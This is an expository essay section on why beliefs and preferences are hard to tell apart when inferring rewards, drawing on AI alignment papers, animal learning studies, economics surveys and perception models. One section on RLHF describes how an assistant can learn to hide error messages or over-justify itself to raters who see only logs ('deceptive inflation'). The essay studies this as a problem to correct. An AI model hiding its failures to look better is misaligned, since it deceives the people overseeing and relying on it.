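The premise that absurd explanations are simple depends on the programming language. One could design a language that expresses the reasonable explanation in a single character, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They require only that it can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number, which seems a modest requirement. A language that favored the reasonable explanation by a wide margin would already have to contain a theory of human rationality.

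Program length alone can't identify a person's reward, even if the shortest program for their behavior contains something that looks like a goal and something that looks like a plan. That possibility is a better objection, because if people really do pursue goals, describing the goals may be the most efficient way to describe what they do, and the search for simplicity would then have found the right structure. But the absurd explanations can use the same program as a component, so somebody still has to recognize which part is the reward.

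As Armstrong and Mindermann say, the premise that reasonable explanations are complicated is a conjecture. They argue for it partly on the grounds that a complete account of a person's biases must be very detailed. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. An account of their preferences would have to specify how much of each price was bias. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures and individuals, and even one person's judgments change with the order of the questions. After thousands of years of thinking about rationality, no one has found a simple rule for separating people's wants from their mistakes.

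These observations make the conjecture plausible, but the variability could also count against the first premise. If a person's stated values change with the order of the questions, there may be no single reward behind the behavior. The overall conclusion does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the reasonable explanation were among the simplest, we could not use simplicity to choose between it and its reversed version.

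The choice between these explanations matters even though no evidence separates them, because a machine that had to help someone could not use the reasonable reward and its negative interchangeably. It could use either if it only had to predict what the person would do. The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, contrasts preferences with scientific theories. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, one can use either, and it hardly matters which is more probable.

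### Assumptions that could take the place of simplicity

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them would be enough for a machine to make similar judgments.

Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance would rule out the reversed planners, but not the explanation that people want to do exactly what they do, which makes everyone perfectly rational. To rule that out, the machine needs the assumption that people sometimes fail to get what they want, and some information about when they fail.

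The most common assumption is that people plan rationally apart from softmax noise. If the world model and discount factor are known, this assumption narrows the candidates from every possible reward function to a set that varies by one free number per state. But people's mistakes are often systematic, and a model that assumes rational planning has to treat them as preferences. For example, Hana keeps buying memberships that she rarely uses. The model would probably conclude that she enjoys buying them, which describes Ivo rather than Hana.

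Researchers can instead build known biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases such as shortsighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. This should help when the list of biases is right, but it would not always be enough, because even an observer who knew exactly how Hana and Ivo discount could not tell them apart.

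A more ambitious idea is to learn the biases from data. In an early attempt that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, a flexible planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to fit an agent with systematic biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this approach on simulated agents in 2019. They found that learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a planner that can learn from data only approximates an exact one, and the approximation lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They concluded that machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Better neural networks may have reduced the loss from approximation since then, but they would not remove the need for a starting assumption, here that people are roughly rational, or for tasks in which the researcher already knows the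 reward.

### False beliefs as a kind of irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann list false beliefs, along with forgetfulness and limited planning, among the ways people fall short of rationality. When Hana buys the membership, she falsely believes she will use it. Separating beliefs from preferences is thus a special case of their problem, in which the observer knows everything about the planner except its world model.

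The special case is easier in one important respect, because beliefs respond to evidence. Ben behaved just like an agent who wanted the bad outcome and believed that button a made it more likely. If an experimenter convinces both that button a raises the chance of the good outcome by 0.9, Ben presses it 97% of the time and the other agent presses it 3% of the time.

An agent could have Ben's beliefs but the opposite preferences, and a planner that favors whichever button scores worse by those preferences. After the lesson, this agent would also press button a 97% of the time. No experiment could distinguish it from Ben, because the reversed preferences and the reversed planner always cancel out. Evidence can expose a false belief, at least in principle, but ruling out a reversed planner requires an assumption about what counts as wanting something.

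### Ratings from people who see only part of what happened

AI developers often ask people directly which of two outputs they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually through the softmax rule, and then train the AI system to earn that reward. If the raters see everything that happened, this method avoids the worst of the problems above, because enough comparisons between complete runs determine the total reward of every run up to a constant, and therefore the best behavior.

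Raters rarely see everything. A chatbot may read web pages that its user never opens, and a coding assistant may run hundreds of commands in the background. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who judges what they believe happened:

log odds of preferring run 1 = γ × ( E[ value of run 1 | what the rater saw ] − E[ value of run 2 | what the rater saw ] )

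The averages are taken over what the rater believes may have happened in each run. Standard RLHF ignores these beliefs and treats the ratings as judgments of what really happened, so the AI system learns to do what looks best to the rater.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and a rater who reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so an empty log could mean either that it never attempted the installation or that it failed and hid the error. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt works half the time, and that a working installation is worth 10, a failure with an error message −4, a hidden failure −8, and no attempt 0. The table compares the real average value of each action with the value it appears to have to a trusting rater, who thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability 0.25, and to a suspicious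 rater, who puts the probability at 0.9.

| Action | Real value | Looks to a trusting rater | Looks to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not attempt it | 0 | −2 | −7.2 |
| Install, show errors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Install, hide errors | 1 | 4 | 1.4 |

With the trusting rater, the assistant learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The assistant looks better than it would if it behaved well, because the rater overestimates it more.

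A suspicious rater solves the problem here, but not in the other example. There, a successful installation normally leaves an empty log, and only errors produce a message. The assistant can also print a long, detailed log, which proves that the installation worked but annoys the user. Suppose the annoyance lowers the value of a success from 10 to 7, and the other values stay the same. The trusting rater believes that an empty log means success with probability 0.9, while the suspicious rater puts that probability at 0.1.

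| Action | Real value | Looks to a trusting rater | Looks to a suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not attempt it | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Install, short log | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Install, long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting rater teaches the assistant to do nothing, since doing nothing never produces an error message. The suspicious rater teaches it to print long logs. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means accepting a worse result to avoid being underestimated. No level of trust would teach the assistant to use the short log, which is the best choice.

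Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the behavior that looks best is not the best, and the best behavior does not look best, then the behavior that RLHF favors must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The same applies to direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

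These errors come from the rater's mistaken beliefs about the assistant, which standard RLHF then records as preferences. A limited view alone would not cause them, because a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would judge it correctly on average without seeing anything. In the first example, a rater who knew that the assistant always attempts the installation and hides errors would read every empty log as a failure and rate the action at its real value of 1.

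There is some evidence that this happens outside toy examples. Lang and colleagues cite an early case in which raters misread the movements of a simulated robot hand, and two studies from 2024 in which models learned deceptive behavior from raters who had partial information or too little time.

### Modeling what raters believe

Developers could correct for raters' beliefs if they knew them. In the first example, the trusting rater gives an empty log a value of −2, which is the product of a belief (a 0.25 chance that the log conceals a failure) and a preference (−8 for a hidden failure). Ada and Ben were indistinguishable because of the same kind of product. The next table shows what a developer who already knows the other values would conclude from that rating under different assumptions about the belief.

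| Assumed chance that an empty log conceals a failure | Inferred value of a hidden failure | Inferred value of hiding errors | What the assistant learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −20 | −5 | Show errors |
| 0.25 (correct) | −8 | 1 | Show errors |
| 0.5 | −4 | 3 | Either |
| 0.8 | −2.5 | 3.75 | Hide errors |
| 1 | −2 | 4 | Hide errors |

The bottom row has the same effect as standard RLHF, which treats the rating of an empty log as the value of a hidden failure. The developer's estimate of the rater's suspicion doesn't have to be exact, but overestimating it by more than a factor of two would still teach the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, if the correct beliefs would have determined those values.

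Sometimes the ratings don't determine the rater's values even when the rater's beliefs are known. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so ratings reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose the rater thinks that one success in ten had errors hidden. Adding 90 to the value of those successes and subtracting 10 from the value of the others leaves every rating the same, but an assistant that learned the altered values would hide errors. Unlike potential shaping, which leaves the best behavior in the original task unchanged, this ambiguity can reverse it. In the example with the long log, however, the ratings and the rater's beliefs together determine the values completely.

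Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four settings, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting did not determine the values.

Real raters' beliefs are much harder to specify, because they differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues suggest modeling only the features that matter to the rater. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), where they analyze when a model of the rater's beliefs can be used to recover the rater's values. They also relax the requirement that the model be exact, requiring only that it be rich enough to cover the beliefs the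 rater might have. They propose building such models from large pretrained AI systems.

In the installation example, a rich enough model would represent "the installation failed" and "the assistant hid an error" as separate features and estimate how strongly an empty log suggests each to the rater. The proposal therefore depends on how well an AI system can predict what people will conclude from incomplete evidence. A system that overestimated how suspicious people are would make the mistake shown in the lower rows of the table.

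Developers can also reduce their dependence on such models by showing raters more. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on a full inspection. In the example, the ratings of empty logs don't reveal the value of a hidden failure, but a rater could supply it by inspecting a single failure and rating it −8.

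## Experiments and data that tell beliefs and preferences apart

A rater who inspects a failed installation no longer has to guess what an empty log means, so the rating depends only on how bad the failure is. Many experiments separate beliefs from preferences in a similar way, by changing or measuring one and assuming that the other stays the same.

### Spoiling the reward or breaking the link

Psychologists who study animal learning have long used two tests to find out whether a rat presses a lever to get food or merely out of habit. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* follows Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine in defining a goal-directed action as one that combines knowledge of what the action causes with the value of the outcome. For a rat at a lever, this amounts to

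value of pressing = [ P(food | press) − P(food | no press) ] × value of the food

Outcome devaluation changes how much an animal wants a reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical version, in which a rat learns to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then has free access to one of the rewards until it has had enough. Contingency degradation changes the animal's belief that its action produces the reward. The experimenter delivers the same food whether or not the rat presses the lever, so pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that works less in both tests was acting on both a belief about the lever and a desire for the food.

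*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a devaluation test on thirty rats, in three groups with different drug treatments, that had learned to press two levers, each for a different reward. The rats ate their fill of one reward and then had five minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered anything. They pressed less on the lever whose reward they had just eaten (F(1,27) = 26.33, p < 0.001), and the effect did not differ significantly between the groups. The rewards must be withheld because a rat that received the food again could learn during the test that pressing its lever was no longer worthwhile. Without the rewards, the rats had to combine what they remembered about the levers with how they now felt about the food.

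Using both tests on the same animals can help show what a treatment has damaged. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, rats learned two actions, took a choice test after devaluation, trained again, and took the same test after degradation. The experimenters suppressed particular connections between the cortex and the thalamus during training and testing. A rat that ignored devaluation but responded to degradation would still know what its actions did but fail to use the food's current value.

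These tests show that an animal's beliefs and preferences both affect its choices, but they don't measure either one. Suppose one rat has Ada's stronger belief and weaker preference for each lever, and another has Ben's weaker belief and stronger preference. If eating their fill of one reward removes three-quarters of its value, both rats will choose the other lever 68% of the time. If free food makes one lever useless, both will choose the other 73% of the time. Experimenters can't easily use the lesson that distinguished Ada from Ben, because it is hard to tell a rat that a lever works nine times out of ten.

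It can also be unclear which factor an experimenter has changed. *Animal emotion* describes an early study in which Balleine trained sated rats to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, then tested some of them when they were hungry. Hunger affected how much rats pressed only if they had already tasted the food while hungry. It presumably made the food more enjoyable to all of them, but only the rats with this experience expected to enjoy it more. A rat that ignores a change in its needs may therefore lack a belief about the food's value, much like Gus, who expected unpleasant pictures to be worse for him than they were.

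### Teaching people the facts

An experimenter can change people's beliefs by telling them something, but they may accept only part of it. When the experimenter taught Ada and Ben how well the buttons worked, an observer had to assume that both fully believed the lesson. Wiswall and Zafar (2011), in *Determinants of College Major Choice*, avoided this assumption by asking people what they believed before and after giving them information.

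In the study, 488 students at New York University estimated how likely they were to graduate in each of four groups of majors or to drop out, and how much they would earn at age 30 in each case. They also answered questions about their ability, working hours and marriage prospects. They then read accurate figures on what Americans with different degrees earn, and answered again. Many had been badly wrong about these figures. On average, the students had overestimated the earnings of women with economics or business degrees by 31%, and those of men by 17%.

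In its simplest form, the analysis uses an equation much like the softmax rule:

log odds of a major = b × log expected earnings + taste + everything else

Both the odds and the earnings are relative to the humanities, and b measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. Comparing students with one another before the lesson gave a b of about 1.6. But if students who enjoy economics also expect to earn more from it, this estimate includes some of the effect of enjoyment.

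A student's tastes should not change in the few minutes it takes to read a table of earnings, so subtracting the first set of answers from the second removes taste from the equation. The estimate of b then fell to 0.15, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.14). Leaving out cases where students changed their expected earnings by more than $50,000 raised it to 0.275, which was distinguishable from zero. If a student is evenly torn between economics and the humanities, and then learns that economics pays 10% more than they thought, their predicted chance of choosing economics rises to 53.8% under the original estimate of b, but only to 50.4% under the estimate of 0.15. Using a fuller model that included all the students' stated beliefs, Wiswall and Zafar concluded that tastes were the main influence on the choice of major.

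Noise in the students' answers seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could also have lowered the second estimate, since taking the difference between two noisy answers adds their noise together. To explain the whole gap, noise would have to account for about nine-tenths of the variation in the students' revisions, but a control group that answered twice without seeing new information gave very consistent answers (a reliability of 0.984).

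The method still assumes that the lesson changed nothing important except the beliefs the survey measured. Learning that engineers earn more might also make students suspect that engineering is harder, which would make them look less interested in money than they are. Or it might make money seem more important to them, which would have the opposite effect. Wiswall and Zafar acknowledge both possibilities.

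The equation's taste term also includes what students would lose by switching majors. Students in their first two years, who have less to lose, responded almost twice as strongly as the full sample. Students can also revise a number in a survey within a few minutes, but they may need longer to reconsider a career.

### Asking people what they believe

Wiswall and Zafar could separate tastes from expectations only because they had asked about expectations. In *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Charles Manski (2004) had already argued that choices alone are not a sufficient basis for studying decisions under uncertainty, and that economists should also ask people for their subjective probabilities.

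One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which many researchers had taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works out what two kinds of proposer would offer under three expectations. The first kind wants as much money as possible, and the second cares equally about both players and maximizes the product of their payoffs. Here are the offers when the sum is $100.

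| Expected chance that the other player accepts | Offer from a selfish proposer | Offer from a fair proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. Asking proposers what they expect would reveal the preferences of some of them. A proposer who offers $50 and has the expectations in the top row must be fair, and one who offers $50 with those in the bottom row must be selfish. But in the middle row both kinds offer $50, so even a perfect measurement of their beliefs would not reveal their preferences. The experimenter would also need to observe a different choice, such as an offer in a game where the other player has to accept. In that game, the selfish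 proposer would keep everything and the fair one would still offer half.

Economists usually assume that people have rational expectations instead of asking them what they expect. Manski finds this assumption implausible in most settings, because ordinary people would have to solve the same statistical problems that economists struggle with. For example, labor economists disagree about how much education raises earnings, so there is little reason to assume that teenagers know. He also shows that a wrong assumption about expectations can badly mislead a researcher about preferences. If young people ignore their own ability when predicting the benefits of college, a researcher who assumes they consider it may conclude that they don't care about those benefits.

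People's answers about their beliefs can be unreliable. If Ben reports a believed difference of 0.4 between the buttons but acts on 0.25, an observer who trusts his answer will put his preference gap at 2.5 instead of 4. In the student survey, 54% of students said before the lesson that their chance of majoring in engineering or computer science was exactly 0% or 100%. Significantly fewer gave such answers after reading about earnings, so some students cannot have been as certain as they first said.

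Those answers also affect the estimates. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Wiswall and Zafar replaced 0% with 0.1%. A change in a student's answer from 0% to 1% then counts about as much as a change from even odds to 10 to 1, although the first change may only reflect how people use the end of a scale.

Manski suggests letting people give a range of probabilities when they are unsure. That would help when beliefs are vague, but not when people act on something other than the belief they report. Someone may say that flying is very safe and still refuse to board a plane. An observer who assumes the person acted on that stated belief will infer an extreme dislike of a tiny risk. But the person may have become convinced of the danger only at the gate, after the survey had accurately recorded a belief that then had no influence on the choice.

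### Watching one agent in several environments

Animals cannot answer surveys, but an experimenter can change the consequences of their actions and watch how the animals respond. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study how much an observer can learn about rewards this way.

Amin and Singh first set aside the ambiguity that no experiment could resolve, which they call representational. It covers the reward's zero point and, because their agent always takes the best action, its unit. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because a different environment might resolve it.

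In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Another square, y, may be worthless, or it may offer a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever it is on the way. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding. In another maze, the agent goes to y, four steps away, instead of x, 11 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, as much as x.

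An experimenter who could build any environment could measure an agent's utilities for 100 states to within 1% of the full range with about 20 environments, because each one can test many states at once. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, keeping the preferred one each time, until only the best state is left. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble until the agent is indifferent, much as Ramsey did to find the utility of the bicycle.

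For real experimenters, who have fewer options, Amin and Singh propose choosing each new environment to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They tested this on ten-by-ten mazes in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. The largest reward was 10, and the best estimate they could get from any single maze was still off by more than 5.

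The method assumes that the agent understands every new maze and acts optimally in it, so it can separate preferences from beliefs only if the agent's beliefs stay accurate as the maze changes. If the agent has missed a new opening in a wall and thinks x is 20 steps away instead of 11, choosing y shows only that y is worth at least 3% as much as x. Mistaken beliefs also distort the results of the gambles. If the agent thinks the good result is only 80% as likely as it really is, a state worth 0.5 will appear to be worth 0.625.

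Giving the agent time to explore would correct these beliefs, but its preferences also have to stay fixed while it explores. For example, a mouse that learns a maze by eating the food in it will become less hungry.

*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a model has captured how a person works. The researcher fits the model to the person's responses to some controlled changes, then tests whether the model behaves like the person under other changes. This is a much harder test than fitting more of the same choices, but its value depends on which changes the researcher picks. For example, the lesson would distinguish Ada's model from Ben's, but a coin toss that sometimes overrode the choice would not.

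### Payments and questions that expose the difference

Researchers can also look for the most revealing change before they make it. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) do this with payments in *Active Inference through Incentive Design in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. (By "active inference" they mean influencing what one observes in order to learn about someone, not Friston's framework.) A leader watches a follower through imperfect sensors and tries to work out which of several known types the follower is. The types can differ in what they want, in how their actions affect the world, or both. An algorithm sets payments for particular actions so that the types behave as differently as possible for the money spent.

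In a simulated ten-by-ten grid with five types, the leader correctly identified the follower's type 29% of the time without payments and 57% of the time with them, compared with 20% for guessing. The payments work because the leader knows how much they are worth to each type and can predict each type's response. Every simulated follower understood how its own actions worked, so the experiment did not include false beliefs. A researcher could add types with false beliefs to the list, but the method would misclassify any follower whose beliefs were not on it.

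Another way to tell beliefs and preferences apart is to ask questions, which costs less than making payments. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who teaches a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table by demonstration. The cup sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes doesn't. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. In the paper's model, each feature's influence on the demonstrations is the product of how much the person cares about it and how consistently they attend to it. The demonstrations therefore look the same whichever of the two is zero.

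Their method identifies features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations after such a message improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations made it worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot's current behavior.

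The improvement was small, and the study didn't test the method on anyone indifferent to the laptop, because Merker and colleagues had told everyone in advance that the robot should stay away from it. An indifferent person might take the message as a hint that they should care and start steering around the laptop, in which case the method would have created the preference it was trying to measure.

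### Going to look

An agent that goes to find something out sometimes reveals its beliefs and desires separately. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studied how people interpret such behavior. In their best-known example, a hungry student looks for lunch on a campus with two parking spots and three possible food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican).

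The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watch this usually conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, even though the Mexican truck never appears.

The reasoning behind this conclusion has two steps. Because the student turned back, he must prefer Korean food to Lebanese. Finding the Lebanese truck therefore could not have made the trip worthwhile, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican one:

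P(Mexican truck) × ( value of Mexican − value of Korean ) > cost of the detour

Both factors on the left must be positive, so one short walk shows the order of all three preferences and something about a belief. The walk doesn't show how large each factor is, because a strong belief can make up for a weak preference, as it did with Ada.

Baker and colleagues built a model that does this reasoning with probabilities. It assumes that the student plans sensibly given his beliefs and updates them when he sees something new, then uses Bayes' rule to infer his beliefs and desires from his path. The 2017 version can also infer what an agent has seen. Participants watched many different paths and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find. The model's estimates followed their ratings closely, although in the 2011 experiment the match was better for desires than for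 beliefs. Two simpler versions did substantially worse. One inferred desires without allowing for false beliefs, and the other left out what the student saw along the way.

The close match is evidence about how people infer beliefs and preferences, but it doesn't show that they infer them correctly, because the student was an animated figure with no lunch preferences to check against. Real students might take the detour just to find out which truck is there. If an active inference agent thinks the hidden truck is equally likely to be Mexican or Lebanese, looking is worth ln 2, or 0.69, in information gain alone. Even an agent that likes Korean food best would take a detour with a penalty of 0.5, and would then come back as the student did.

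An observer could test this by telling the student that the Mexican truck is away for the day, but not whether the far spot is empty or has the Lebanese truck. A student who wants Mexican food would then stop taking the detour, while a curious one would still go and look.

### Answers on a continuous scale

A choice between two buttons gives very little information about the process behind it. Experimenters can learn more by asking people to reproduce something they have just seen, such as the angle of a tilted bar, because each answer has an error of a particular size and direction. Bayesian models of perception explain these errors with three components. The prior describes which angles people expect. Sensory noise limits how precisely they see each angle. The loss function, which plays the role of preferences, describes how much errors of different sizes matter to them.

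These components can be hard to separate. In the simplest case, a person estimates a quantity by averaging what they expected and what they saw, and the weight on what they saw is

σ₀² / ( σ₀² + σ² )

where σ₀ is the uncertainty in the person's prior and σ is their sensory noise. The weight is 0.8 when σ₀ is 2 and σ is 1, and also when σ₀ is 4 and σ is 2. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found that this made the two hard to estimate together from simulated data. Fixing σ at its true value, as if from a separate perception test, considerably improved the estimate of the other.

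Earlier researchers were often pessimistic about recovering all three components from behavior. A 2025 preprint, *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, and Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) set out the full argument in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*. They assume that the penalty for an error is proportional to its size raised to some power p. When p is 2, the person minimizes the squared error, and higher values mean the person cares more about avoiding large errors.

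If the experimenter knows p and the sensory noise is small, they can infer both the noise at each angle and the prior from enough answers. People's answers for nearby angles overlap less where they see angles more precisely, so the experimenter can infer the noise from the overlap. They can then infer the prior from the direction and size of people's average errors.

If p is unknown and the noise has the same overall level on every trial, the prior and the loss function can stand in for each other. Let J(θ) be the Fisher information at angle θ, a measure of how precisely the person sees that angle. Hahn and colleagues prove that, when the noise is small, a person with exponent p₁ and a given prior is indistinguishable from one with exponent p₂ and

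new prior(θ) ∝ old prior(θ) × J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

Suppose the smallest change in angle a person can detect is half as large for a vertical bar as for a diagonal one, which makes J four times as large for vertical bars. The person considers all angles equally likely and minimizes squared error. A researcher who assumed different loss functions would draw the following conclusions from the same answers.

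| Assumed loss function | Inferred prior for vertical, relative to diagonal |
|---|---|
| Reports the most probable angle | 0.35 |
| p = 2 (correct) | 1 |
| p = 4 | 2 |
| p = 8 | 8 |

Depending on the assumption, the person seems to expect vertical bars to be rare, average or very common.

Using at least two levels of noise usually removes the ambiguity. An experimenter can change the noise by showing the bar for a shorter or longer time, and doesn't need to know exactly how much the noise changes. Both explanations predict that average errors grow roughly in proportion to the variance of the noise, but their exact predictions differ slightly. A small adjustment to the prior can hide this difference at one noise level, but generally no single adjustment can hide it at two.

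Hahn and colleagues checked this with an earlier experiment in which people saw tilted patterns for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials at one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst values of p generally differed by less than 5, but the difference could exceed 20 when the same number of trials was split between two very different exposure times. Across all of the nearly 10,000 trials, a high p, such as 8, and a roughly uniform prior fit best. Assuming squared error, as is usual, would therefore have distorted the estimate of what these people expected. In simulations, going from one noise level to four often helped more than doubling the number of trials.

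Some models remain ambiguous however many noise levels the experimenter uses. These models are rare in a mathematical sense, but they include a common model of how people judge durations, in which noise grows in proportion to the duration and the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Hahn and colleagues suggest first exposing people to an unusual mix of durations, such as mostly short and long ones with few in between. If this changes the prior but not the loss function, several noise levels are enough to identify both, according to their simulations.

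That remedy again relies on changing a belief while a preference stays fixed. The theory also assumes that people use Bayes' rule to combine their prior with what they see, and that they estimate their own sensory noise accurately. It further assumes that they treat errors in either direction as equally bad. Hahn and colleagues proved their results for quantities on a single continuous scale, such as angles and durations. They note that their framework does not cover models with discrete hidden states, which include the T-maze and many other active inference models.
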